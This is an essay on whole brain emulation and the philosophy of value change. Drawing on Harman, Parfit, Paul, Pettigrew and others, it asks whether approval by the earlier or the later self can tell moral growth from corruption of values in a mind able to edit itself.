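# Telling moral growth from the corruption of values in a mind that can edit itself

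## What is a self-editing mind, and why is its own judgement of a change suspect?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Researchers would measure the structure and activity of that person's brain, then write a program that reproduces its working closely enough to think and act as the person would. The program, also called an emulation, would have her memories, habits of speech and attachments. Nobody has built one for a human being, and researchers working on the problem expect it to take decades. Philosophers are interested in emulations because people could alter them in a way they can't alter a living brain. Anyone with access to the program, including the emulated person herself, could change what she cares about.

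Some of those changes would be improvements. People do become kinder or less vain over a lifetime, and a mind with good tools might get there sooner. Other changes would ruin her but leave her content. The two are hard to tell apart because the mind judging the change has already been altered by it.

### From a brain to a program

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation gets those outputs by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write new entries in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary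 leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The "digital twin" that a Stanford institute announced in November 2026 would not be an emulation either. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train one model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, so it would not copy any one person's wiring.

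The difference is large for values. A program that imitates a kind woman might contain nothing that corresponds to her kindness, but an emulation would contain whatever in her brain makes her kind, stored as numbers that somebody could change.

Building one takes three steps. Researchers first record the brain at work, using implanted electrodes or microscopes that detect the glow of specially treated neurons as they fire. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image each section, and trace the neurons and their connections through the stack to make a wiring map called a connectome. Finally, they write equations for the neurons and use the recordings to set values such as the strength of each connection and how fast a neuron recovers after firing.

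No one yet knows how much detail a faithful copy needs. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or the copy may also need hormones, supporting cells and individual molecules. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that connections missed in the scan could erase or distort memories. They also expect that leaving a biological body would itself shift a person's desires and goals. An emulation may therefore start with slightly different values from the person who was scanned.

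In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. He is fairly confident that it would be conscious. If tiny devices replaced a person's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did, her behaviour would never change, and he finds it implausible that her experience could fade away without her noticing. He is unsure whether the emulation would be the same person, and he admits that he would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain. Whatever the answers to these questions, the problem with edited values arises for any emulation that forms judgements about itself and can act on them.

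### What software allows

A living brain is hard to access, even for the person it belongs to. Drugs spread well beyond the cells they are meant for, and nobody can put back tissue that an operation has removed.

An operator could pause an emulation, save its complete state and restart it from there a year later. Linssen and Koene expect providers to sell backups at different intervals, and they note that with enough computing power an emulation could run faster or slower than real time almost at will. They also describe an intervention with no medical counterpart, in which an operator replaces all the neurons of one type with another variant from a library, region by region, while the program runs.

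An emulation could also make thousands of copies of itself, give them different modifications, test them over a long period and delete the ones that turned out badly, as Sotala (2012) describes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Whether it is permissible to do this to conscious copies is a separate question. The modifications he has in mind include removing the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. Pain is another obvious target. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap to emulation, suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems altogether.

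Sotala warns that a mind with such tools must understand its own architecture before it can tell which changes are sensible, and that uploads may lack that understanding because they inherit a brain nobody designed. Early edits would probably be crude for this reason. Turning down a whole kind of feeling, for example, looks much easier than removing one opinion.

Research is still far from any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 complete connectomes existed only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and nobody had recorded even nine in ten of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes the closest attempt at human scale. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of biological time, with wiring largely guessed from an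 MRI scan. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain steering a virtual body towards food. Its own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), says that learning and internal states, among other things, were largely missing. Critics doubted that the fly's wiring explained much of the behaviour. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that one group trained a model of a worm's nervous system to walk a fly's body too. Estimates in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, put full fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. A model that barely learns cannot come to care about something new, so no present system seriously raises the problem.

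### Better values and acceptable routes

A mind's values are the things it cares about for their own sake, and how much it cares about each, as shown in its considered choices. Someone who carries an umbrella only to protect her papers values the papers, or whatever they are for, rather than dryness itself.

Values change in ordinary lives as well. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that the change can be gradual or abrupt, and can come from outside, from within, or from nothing in particular. Value drift is a change in values, for better or worse, that nobody chose as such. A direct edit changes the brain, or its emulation, by some means other than giving the mind reasons or experiences to weigh. There are two kinds of direct edit. A content edit installs or removes a particular value, such as loyalty to a certain company. A capacity edit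 alters an ability that the mind uses in judging, such as memory, attention or empathy, without determining what the mind will conclude.

Whether a change was for the better depends on the values it produced. Moral growth is a change that improves a mind's values by some standard other than the fact that the change happened, and corruption is a change that makes them worse by such a standard. Without that standard, every change could count as growth simply because the mind, judging by its new values, approves of them.

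A change in values is legitimate if it came about by an acceptable process, whatever values resulted. People disagree about what makes a process acceptable, and one common answer is that the person herself must have steered it. A legitimate change can make someone's values worse, much as a fair election can put a bad government in office. For example, a student might read widely, argue honestly with her friends and end up despising the poor, though few would forbid the process that led her there. An illegitimate change can also improve someone's values, as when a stranger slips a drug into a miser's drink and the miser wakes up generous. Almost everyone would condemn that process despite the result.

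An account of moral growth has to cover the values a person ends up with as well as the route to them, because judging the route alone would not show that the student's values got worse. The route may be easier to agree on, since people who disagree about which values are best may still agree that nobody should tamper with another person's drink.

### The changed judge

People usually check a decision by looking back on it. A woman who left her umbrella at home and got soaked can tell that she chose badly. She now knows that it rained, and she judges the choice by the same standard she had before the walk, her dislike of getting wet.

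Looking back stops working in this way when the decision changes the standard used to judge it. Suppose an edit leaves a mind caring only about chess. If asked a year later whether the edit was good, the mind will consult what it cares about, notice that it plays far more chess than before, and answer yes. It will answer sincerely and without any error in reasoning. It would also have answered yes if the edit had made it more compassionate instead.

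Call approval by the mind as it is after the change later endorsement, and approval by the mind as it was before the change prior endorsement. Later endorsement is evidence of growth only so far as it is more likely after growth than after corruption. In the notation of probability, its weight depends on the ratio

P(approves | growth) / P(approves | corruption).

If an edit also makes the mind approve of it, the probability of approval is close to one whether the edit is growth or corruption. The ratio of the two probabilities is then also close to one, so the mind's approval should leave a listener about as uncertain as before.

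The difficulty predates talk of emulation. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may "nudge" its citizens towards certain choices if the nudge makes them better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection that L. A. Paul and Sunstein later raised. Some choices lead to experiences that change a person's values, so someone nudged into such a choice may call the nudge legitimate afterwards only because her values have changed. Becoming a parent is the standard example of a choice that may change a person's values. The puzzle in Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* is whether someone deciding about having a child should consult the values she holds now, those she will hold as a parent, or something else.

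An emulation faces the same puzzle with fewer safeguards. Parenthood changes people gradually, in ways that many others have experienced and can describe. An edit could instantly change a mind in a way no human has ever changed, and could also alter its disposition to approve of the change. Backups help only if somebody wants to restore them. Sotala imagines an upload that relieves its stress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. Such a mind, he writes, "may no longer want to fix its broken state". He suggests proving in advance that a modification leaves the mind's current goals unchanged, or testing it on copies first. With either remedy, the unedited mind makes the decision, which helps guard against accidents. But requiring proof that current goals have survived would rule out moral growth along with corruption.

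An edited mind can still disapprove of the change if the edit left some of its values in place. A mind made greedy, for example, may still care about honesty and be appalled to catch itself cheating. The more values an edit changes, the fewer grounds the mind has left for objecting. Capacity edits can do damage even without instilling approval. A mind with dulled empathy may look back carefully and in good faith, yet miss what is wrong because it used to rely on empathy to notice.

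### A surgeon in three versions

Suppose a surgeon lives as an emulation and operates through robotic hands. Her patients' pain distresses her, which makes her careful. But the distress also makes her dwell on bad cases for weeks and occasionally break off a procedure she should have finished. Then the distress drops to a fraction of what it was.

In version A she turns down her distress herself, in one afternoon, with a direct edit. In version B the change takes years. She operates, argues with colleagues about what her distress is good for, changes her mind more than once, and gradually feels less of it. In version C she buys a memory upgrade to recall case histories better, and her distress falls as a side effect that nobody foresaw.

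Suppose that she ends up with the same attitude to pain in all three versions. She still treats pain as bad and relieves it, but she gives it somewhat less weight than she used to against the speed and success of an operation. In each version, she approves of the change when asked a year later and says it has made her a better surgeon.

She may be right. Her old distress may have exaggerated the importance of brief pain and kept some patients from a good result. Or it may have been her only reliable way of recognizing when a patient had had enough, in which case she has lost something and cannot feel the loss. Her approval of the change cannot show which is true, because the distress was part of what she would have used to judge it.

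The three versions produce identical values in different ways. Version A is a capacity edit that she chose, and version B involves no direct edit. Version C is value drift, since she chose a better memory but what she cares about changed too. A test based only on the resulting values must give the same result for all three, so a test that passes B and fails C must use other information.

Some tests depend on who approves of the change. This might be the surgeon before the change, the surgeon after it, some combination of the two, or an idealised judge, which is an imagined version of her with more knowledge and better reasoning. Other tests depend on how the change came about, and would distinguish the years of argument from the afternoon with the settings. Still others depend on whether the self persists, so that the calmer surgeon is recognisably the same woman and true to what she was.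 If she trusts none of these tests, she could choose freezing, which prevents an emulation's values from changing at all. That would protect her from the side effects of the memory upgrade, but it would also stop her from learning anything about pain from her colleagues.

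## Is a change of values good if the later self approves of it?

The calmer surgeon has operated both with the old distress and without it. Before the change, she could only guess what it would be like to sleep after a hard operation. If anybody can compare the two lives, it seems to be her, because she remembers both, and she prefers the calmer one.

People trust their expected later approval as a guide to everyday choices. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. Someone choosing between a job with more money and a job with more time for family may reason in the same way. By "glad" Harman means preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would otherwise have happened, which doesn't require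 feeling cheerful. A mind that later endorses an edit to its values is glad of the edit in this sense.

Harman thinks such reasoning is usually good, but she argues that it can fail even when the later self is well informed and entirely reasonable. If she is right, the later self can approve of a change of values that was for the worse.

### The future self as an expert

It is sometimes easy to explain why later approval fails to justify a choice. Harman imagines a drug that warps her perception so badly that she makes choices that seriously harm her, yet is happy with them and glad she took the drug. Knowing in advance that she will be glad gives her no reason to take it. She also imagines an expedition on which misleading evidence will convince her that she has made an important discovery and that the trip was worth the expense. Her gladness would be unreasonable after the drug and ill-founded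 after the expedition, so she sets both cases aside and considers the remaining ones.

For the remaining cases she formulates a principle called Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably believes that they will later prefer some outcome, that this preference will be reasonable, and that they will then be at least as able as now to know the facts and to judge what is valuable. Under the principle, they should already prefer that outcome. If the principle were true, it would justify the step from "I'll be glad" to "I should".

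Harman models it on a principle about belief, Reflection for Beliefs. Suppose an engineer learns that by tomorrow, after reading a report, she will reasonably be 80 per cent confident that a bridge is unsafe. It would be odd for her to stay unworried until then. Whether the bridge is safe won't change overnight, so she can treat her better-informed later self as an expert on the same question she is asking now.

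There is an older and stricter rule, with no condition about being reasonable. Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends it against critics eleven years after proposing it. In symbols, the original rule is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r,

where P₀ is the probability a person gives to some claim A today and P₁ is the probability she will give it at a later time. On the supposition that she will later give A the probability r, she should give it r now.

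Van Fraassen illustrates the idea with a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain at six in the evening, although his own procedures guarantee that the morning update will put it below 20 per cent. Something is plainly wrong with the evening forecast. He applies the same thought to values. A boy called Pierino treats one block as worth three marbles, and knows that in a year he will treat one marble as worth three blocks. Today he will sell three marbles for one block, and next year he will give nine blocks to buy them back, losing eight blocks even though he could foresee both trades. To avoid such losses, he must now value blocks and marbles at a rate within the range he expects he might hold later. Since Pierino is certain how his tastes will change, he would have to adopt next year's tastes today.

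By 1995 van Fraassen no longer relied on arguments of this type, though he still found them useful for thinking. Pierino's losses show that a foreseen change of taste can cost money. But a trader could take his money just as easily if his tastes were about to get worse, so the losses are no evidence that the later tastes should take priority.

### A pill that distorts judgement

David Christensen published a well-known counterexample to van Fraassen's rule in 1991. In it, a drug called LSQ makes anyone who takes it 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. The rule would require a person who is certain that she will take LSQ tonight to be 99 per cent confident now that she can fly.

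Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, repairs the rule in two stages. The first is to restrict it to people who are certain that they will receive only true evidence and will respond to it rationally. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs adds a correction for everybody else:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what her later evidence will support. If she expects no distortion, D is zero and the rule is the same as the original. In the pill case, suppose she now gives herself one chance in a thousand of being able to fly, and nothing she could learn by tomorrow would justify more. Then D is 0.99 − 0.001, or 0.989. Subtracting it from 0.99 gives one in a thousand, so her future conviction doesn't change her current estimate.

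A distorted later opinion can keep most of its worth if the earlier self knows roughly how big the distortion will be. Briggs also discusses Persi, a magician who can persuade anybody that he knows how a coin has landed. His listener thinks there is a one in ten chance that he will be guessing. Even a guess is right half the time, so D is only 0.05, and she should be 95 per cent confident that whatever he convinces her of will be true.

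Estimating D is much harder for values than for beliefs. The rules of probability fix how strongly evidence supports a claim, but the earlier self has mainly its present values by which to judge a change in values, and it may count any large change as distortion. One of Briggs's cases comes close to this problem. An agnostic is thinking of joining a doctoral programme whose professors hold that people may choose what to believe, and she expects to come out 90 per cent confident that God exists. She might think the programme would ruin her standards of evidence, teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has always missed, or do some of each. She can calculate D once she has decided which description is right, but the formula doesn't help her decide.

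### Reasonable gladness about the worse choice

In one of Harman's main cases, which involve no pill or false evidence, a fourteen-year-old is considering having a child. If she does, she will love the child and will not wish that she had waited. Harman argues that she should still wait, because she would be a better mother later and her own life would go much better.

One might reply that the girl would be glad either way. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child and be glad of him. The same reasoning then supports both having a child now and waiting, so it can't be sound in both cases. Harman accepts this but thinks it doesn't explain the mistake. People who expect to be glad whatever they choose often conclude that either choice would be reasonable, and for the fourteen-year-old that conclusion is still false.

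Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice doesn't help either, because the worse choice can produce the stronger approval. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. If Mary has the child anyway, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she refrains, she will feel only mildly satisfied at having been prudent.

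On Harman's explanation, attachment can make a preference reasonable. Between the decision and the later judgement, the young mother has come to love her child, but she need not have learned anything new or become a worse judge. She can admit that things would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer having had this child. Before conceiving, she has no such attachment, so the same preference would be unreasonable. Reflection for Desires therefore fails even though the later self meets all its conditions. The aim of belief is always truth, but what a person may reasonably prefer changes with her loves and her character.

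Pettigrew varies the case so that the better choice is hard to dispute. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, her child will not face that risk. Because waiting would mean having a different child, she will be glad of whichever child she has. It would still be wrong for her to conceive now on the grounds that she will be glad later.

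Harman's closest example to a self-editing mind is a woman considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The woman is lazy and dislikes authority, and she doesn't mind either trait. Service would make her tougher and more respectful and teach her to value toughness and respect, so she would be glad she had joined. Harman thinks this gladness is a poor reason to join, although she concedes that the reasoning looks better here than in her other examples. Joining may be a good idea, but the reason to join has to be what is good about toughness and respect.

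### The dispute over deafness

Harman's most controversial example concerns the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie. They can give him a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve. If they decline, they can expect him to grow up happy, with friendships and interests shaped by his deafness. They will then love the man he becomes and will not wish he had turned out very different. Harman grants that this preference will be reasonable, but thinks they should still choose the implant. In her view, being deaf limits a life in important ways, and the experiences it makes possible do not outweigh the loss.

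Many deaf people reject this, and so do several philosophers of disability. Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, sees too little reason to think Stevie's life would go better with the implant. She cites Elizabeth Barnes, Anita Silvers and others for the view that at least some disabilities are differences from the usual body and are not in themselves worse. On this view, many of the hardships deaf people face come from the way other people have arranged things. Howard also thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably believe her deaf friends when they say they are glad to be deaf, without suspecting them of making the best of a bad situation.

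To refute Reflection for Desires, Harman needs only the modest claim that the parents are not bound to prefer leaving Stevie deaf. She needs the stronger claim, that deafness is considerably worse, to show separately that a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way she ought to care about. The young mother's case can't show this, since her choice was at least better for the child who would otherwise not exist. Someone who rejects the premise about deafness can therefore keep the objection to later endorsement and rely on the case of the fourteen-year-old or of Deborah.

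Deafness also shows that a dispute about values can continue however many people say they are glad. Stevie would probably approve of either decision, and his approval would not change either side's position.

### Looking at the life not chosen

Howard thinks Harman still gives too much weight to whether someone will be glad of her choice. Suppose the alternative to working on the paper is an evening with an old friend. The writer would be glad of either, so her gladness doesn't show which is better, even though no attachment or change of character is involved. Harman's original example seemed convincing because readers assumed that the writer would regret the film. For Howard, the fact that someone will be glad of a choice doesn't support it unless we also consider how she would feel about the alternatives.

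Howard is mainly interested in decisions that people make for others, as an operator might for an emulation. She takes a case from the journalist A. J. Liebling, who reported that an old circus clown was grateful to his father for breaking his legs in childhood, because it gave him a comical walk. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but he could also have predicted that a son with sound legs would be glad of them without having to talk himself into it. The clown's gratitude is suspect because the injury left him with few other ways to live, and people in that position often come to prefer what they can still have. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. The father should have compared the two futures and left his son's legs alone.

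Howard concludes that a choice has support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman had doubted a similar rule because, if love can make it reasonable to be glad of a worse outcome, some kind of aversion might make it reasonable to regret a better one. She left open whether such aversions exist.

A case that Pettigrew uses against another proposal is also a problem for Howard's rule. Someone without children rates a life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. If she adopts, her enthusiasm for life in general collapses, and she rates parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. If she doesn't adopt, she keeps her old ratings. She would be glad to have adopted, since 12 is more than 8, and she would regret not adopting, since 128 is more than 120. But adopting takes her from a life she values at 120 to one she values at 12.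 Being glad she adopted means only that she ranks parenthood above childlessness, which leaves open how good either life is.

An emulation could carry out Howard's comparison instead of imagining it. The surgeon could run an unedited copy of herself for a year alongside the edited one and then question both. If the unedited copy wished that she had turned the distress down, her regret would be some evidence that the edit was good, because she had not been edited. If each copy were content with her own condition, as people often are, their answers would not settle whether the edit was good.

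### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test for nudges is a version of later endorsement. A nudge steers people's choices by how the options are presented, without removing any. Pettigrew takes the test to depend on what the people nudged would say afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no biases. We should also ask whether they are glad of the nudge itself, not just the choice it led to, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. Pettigrew points out that the test is Harman's reasoning in the third person: "you'll be glad I did it".

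The test works well in some circumstances. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds it straightforward when a nudge helps people get something they already wanted, and he treats help with self-control as a second kind of case. The test runs into trouble when people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or when the nudge creates the preferences they use to judge it. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's admission that people whose preference a nudge has created "will be happy and possibly grateful".

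Pettigrew describes an extreme example, building on an objection by L. A. Paul and Sunstein. A man is firmly opposed to adopting a child. He has close friends and spends much of his free time at an evening club for disabled adults. His government wants him to adopt, and it covertly uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. Within months he loves the child more than anything else. When officials reveal what they did, he says he is glad they did it. The nudge passes the test of later approval, but it seems incompatible with his running his own life.

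The test's ideal conditions don't protect him, because they would remove mistakes in his reasoning and he isn't making any. He knows the facts and really loves the child. The government changed the standard by which he judges, and the test leaves that standard in place. The young mother's case raised doubts about whether gladness proves that a choice was the better one, but here the doubt is whether it proves that the process was acceptable. Later endorsement can therefore fail as a test of legitimate change as well as of moral growth.

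In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people may be happy with their choices either way. They suggest that welfare might decide between the choices, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Welfare would settle only part of the question for an edit to a mind's values, since a mind with corrupted values may be doing very well.

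### Approval that the edit produced

Harman thinks that when gladness is good evidence, its source makes it so. If she works on her paper, things will go better, and that fact explains both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Gladness from some other sources is not good evidence. She lists unreasonableness, misleading evidence, attachment to someone, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last could apply to the surgeon in all three versions. Even after years of argument with colleagues, she may find the anxious woman she once was so foreign that she can't seriously wish to be her.

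Later approval can help justify a choice even if it exists only because of that choice. Howard points to children who dread their piano lessons and later value being able to play. They would not have come to value it without the lessons, and their parents were not wrong to count on this. A stricter proposal that disqualified all such approval would therefore rule out too much.

Howard draws a better distinction while discussing an example from John Rawls. A psychiatrist gives a patient shock treatment that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs with another, and the patient then approves of the treatment. The psychiatrist cites her approval to justify the treatment, but the only explanation he can give for her approval is that he administered the treatment. Howard agrees that the approval adds little to the justification if the psychiatrist simply implanted it. But she thinks it may count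 if the patient developed new values over time and can defend them independently, since everyone's values have some cause.

For a self-editing mind, "independently" must mean through evidence, values or abilities that the edit did not change. An edit that installs a love of chess could easily also install a readiness to talk about the game's beauty. When an edit installs approval along with a value, that approval is not evidence that the change was good. Briggs's correction for the pill gives the same result, because no evidence remains once the earlier self subtracts the approval that the edit would have produced anyway.

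Most edits probably wouldn't guarantee the later self's approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mind would approve of nine in ten edits that improved its values and four in ten that corrupted them, because its untouched values would often object to the bad ones. For a listener who starts at even odds, approval should raise the probability of growth to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 per cent. A complaint should raise the probability of corruption to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent. Whenever an edit pushes a mind towards approving, a complaint is more informative than approval, so it makes sense to take even a faint complaint seriously.

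The surgeon's approval is also better evidence on some subjects than on others. She can report that she sleeps, no longer dwells on bad cases and finishes procedures she would once have abandoned. Her colleagues can check much of this against the hospital's records. She also thinks a patient's brief pain matters less than she used to believe, but she formed that opinion with her distress turned down, and the records don't show how much pain is worth avoiding.

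## Is a change of values good if the earlier self approved of it?

The surgeon could decide on the change before it happens, while she still feels her distress at full strength. If she then agrees to lose most of it, the edit can't have produced her approval.

### Asking before the edit

Hospitals already require surgeons to get a patient's consent before operating. Consent given afterwards would not be accepted if the operation itself had made the patient more agreeable. Consent matters partly because people have a claim to decide what happens to their own bodies and minds, even when they decide badly. The miser with the drugged drink and the man whose government manoeuvred him into adopting a child never had the chance to decide. If a change is legitimate only when the person endorsed it beforehand, neither of these changes is legitimate, however grateful the two men become.

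Requiring prior endorsement also protects a mind from edits that would make it approve of them afterward. An edit that leaves someone caring only about chess can't change her judgment the day before, when she still loves her family and her work. She can see what she would lose, so she will refuse.

This protection depends on asking the right earlier self. Suppose the surgeon cuts her own distress by a tenth every month, and each month the slightly calmer woman approves one more cut. After a year, about 28 per cent of it remains (0.9¹²). The woman who made the first cut might have refused to lose nearly three quarters at once, even though she approved each step along the way. An attacker could make large changes faster by first editing a mind to be easily persuaded and then asking its permission for everything else. To prevent this, someone has to choose one earlier self and check each later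 change with her. With an emulation, that could mean restarting last January's backup and asking her.

Even sincere approval may not cover every effect of a change. In version A, the surgeon may have wanted only to sleep and finish her operations, without considering that she would come to give pain less weight. In version C, she agreed only to the memory upgrade, so she had not approved the change in her values beforehand.

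### The nobleman's promise

People sometimes try to give their earlier self authority over their later one. The best-known example is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask, and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

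Normally the person who received a promise can release the other person from it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order not to. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when the person's judgement is clouded, as when a smoker makes a friend promise not to give her cigarettes and later begs for one. That exception doesn't apply to the middle-aged Russian, who is thinking clearly.

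Parfit suggests that the wife may still have to keep her word if she sees her husband's life as a series of selves, linked more or less closely by memory, character and intention. She made the promise to the young man, and only he could release her from it. He is gone, so her position is much like that of someone who promised a dying friend to help his children.

The story helps explain why someone might regard the loss of an ideal as a kind of death, and why a woman who loved the man might stay loyal to who he was. Parfit does not claim to have proved that she must. He had already told the story in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where he said that his view of persons makes such claims more plausible but does not entail them.

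The story gives no reason to think the young man's ideals were better. In the 1973 version he speaks only of his "later self", and "corrupted" appears in the retelling. In both versions, the description is his own. A young nobleman who despised the peasants could ask his wife for the opposite promise, so that no later fit of compassion would lead him to give away the family's land. She would have the same reason to keep her promise as the socialist's wife. I suspect most readers side with the young socialist because they share his sympathy for the peasants.

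In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) argues that the story has an internal problem. On Parfit's account, a promise binds only the self who made it, and only the self who received it can waive it. So if the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man signed away somebody else's land, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed her as well, so the promise may no longer bind her. And if her husband's loss of ideals counts as a death, she is his widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife. The husband also kept many of his memories, traits and projects when he lost his socialism, so he presumably kept some of his right to release her.

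An emulation that locks its own settings makes Beck's difficulty more acute, because the earlier self is deciding what mind the later self will have. Pettigrew calls this the binding problem. Many philosophers think that taking away people's options makes them less autonomous. If each self has its own claim to autonomy, the lock infringes the later self's claim, but if the claim belongs to the whole person, setting the lock may be a way of exercising it.

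Binding one's later self is easier to defend when the aim is to resist temptation. In one of Pettigrew's cases, a man at work wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows he will want thirty once he logs on. An app that cuts him off after five minutes frustrates him briefly, but he wanted the limit before he logged on and is glad of it afterwards. The Russian never regains his ideals, so only his younger self supports the promise.

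### Wanting to want

If coming first gives an earlier self no authority, something else must give one self priority over another. One candidate comes from Harry Frankfurt's work on the will, which began with a 1971 paper. He observed that people have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. Two addicts may crave the same drug, but one hates his craving and the other is content with it. Frankfurt thought the addict who hates his craving takes sides against it, and that his will is free only if he acts on the desires he wants to act on.

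Someone facing an edit could ask which values she would prefer to have. A miser might hoard every coin and still wish he were generous. An edit that made him generous would go against what he wants to do with his money, but it would satisfy his second-order desire, which is a desire about what to want. Checking second-order desires therefore allows some moral growth that checking only what he wants to do would forbid.

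Pettigrew objects that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. Before adopting a child, the man with the evening club prefers being someone who puts his friends and the club ahead of raising one. Afterwards he prefers being someone who puts the child first. He would therefore have to decide which second-order preferences to consult, the earlier or the later ones. Pettigrew also asks why second-order preferences should have priority, since a person can end an inner conflict by changing either side of it. An emulated addict would be at peace with himself whether he deleted the craving or his dislike of it.

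The same difficulty affects theories on which people are autonomous only if they would, on reflection, endorse their desires. Pettigrew asks when they must endorse them. If the endorsement must come while they have the desires, an addict who has come to approve of his craving may count as autonomous. If it must come earlier, the devoted adoptive father does not count, because he once did not want that life. Pettigrew calls this the problem of the fractured self. The theories assume a single stable self that judges its desires, but a person whose values change many times may have no such self.

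### Approving of the unknown

An earlier self could be badly informed even if its authority were undisputed. Ruth Chang's *Transformative Choices* (2015) opens with a joke in which an angel offers the head of a philosophy department a choice of wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom, sits in silence for a while, and then says that she should have taken the money.

Chang also describes Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when an operation in 1999 partly restored his sight. While blind, he had broken downhill skiing records and invented a GPS system for the blind. With partial sight, he found it hard to hold a conversation while looking at the other person.

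L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why such changes are hard to approve in advance. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and some change what people want. Paul focuses on experiences that do both, such as having a first child or, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. People usually make big decisions by imagining how each option would feel and choosing the one they expect to like best. They can't do this properly for a transformative experience, because they don't know what it will be like or what they will like afterward.

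The surgeon has never watched a patient suffer without feeling much distress. If Paul is right, she may be unable to imagine that experience well enough to judge whether she wants it. Both consenting and refusing would then be partly a guess. A report from an edited copy would help only a little, since the copy would already have the new preferences.

Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of what she calls revelation. A person can rationally accept the experience if she values finding out who she will become, and decline it if she doesn't. This may make the choice rational, but the person's approval then loses most of its value as evidence that the change is good, because someone who accepts an edit out of curiosity would accept it whether it would make her kinder or crueller.

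*Choosing to be changed* offers a better basis for approval in the commitments a person already has. In its example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and those commitments give her a reason to go whatever the experience is like. This reasoning is less useful when an edit would weaken the commitment itself. The surgeon's concern for pain could justify caring less about pain only if she expected her patients to be better off as a result.

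Chang is less worried than Paul because she thinks experiences nobody can know about beforehand are very rare. That may be true of human lives, but an emulation could have such experiences far more often by making changes to itself that no human brain has undergone.

### Working towards a half-grasped value

Moral learning would be hopeless if people could pursue only values they already understood. Agnes Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that people can rationally work towards a value before they fully grasp it, a process she calls aspiration.

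A student who finds opera dull might still go every month because she suspects that she is missing something. She can already give some reasons, such as that a friend loves it and she would like to understand why. She also hopes to hear what her friend hears, but she will see the full force of that reason only if she succeeds. Callard calls reasons of this kind proleptic. The person can appreciate part of such a reason now, but she will fully appreciate the rest only if she becomes the person she is trying to be. Her grasp of opera's value improves as she works at it, so there is no single moment when she decides on the basis of the whole reason.

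Callard doubts that approving of a new value is enough to acquire it. People judge possible values by the ones they already have. For example, a woman may conclude that, as a feminist, she ought to care about a form of activism, but still not care about it.

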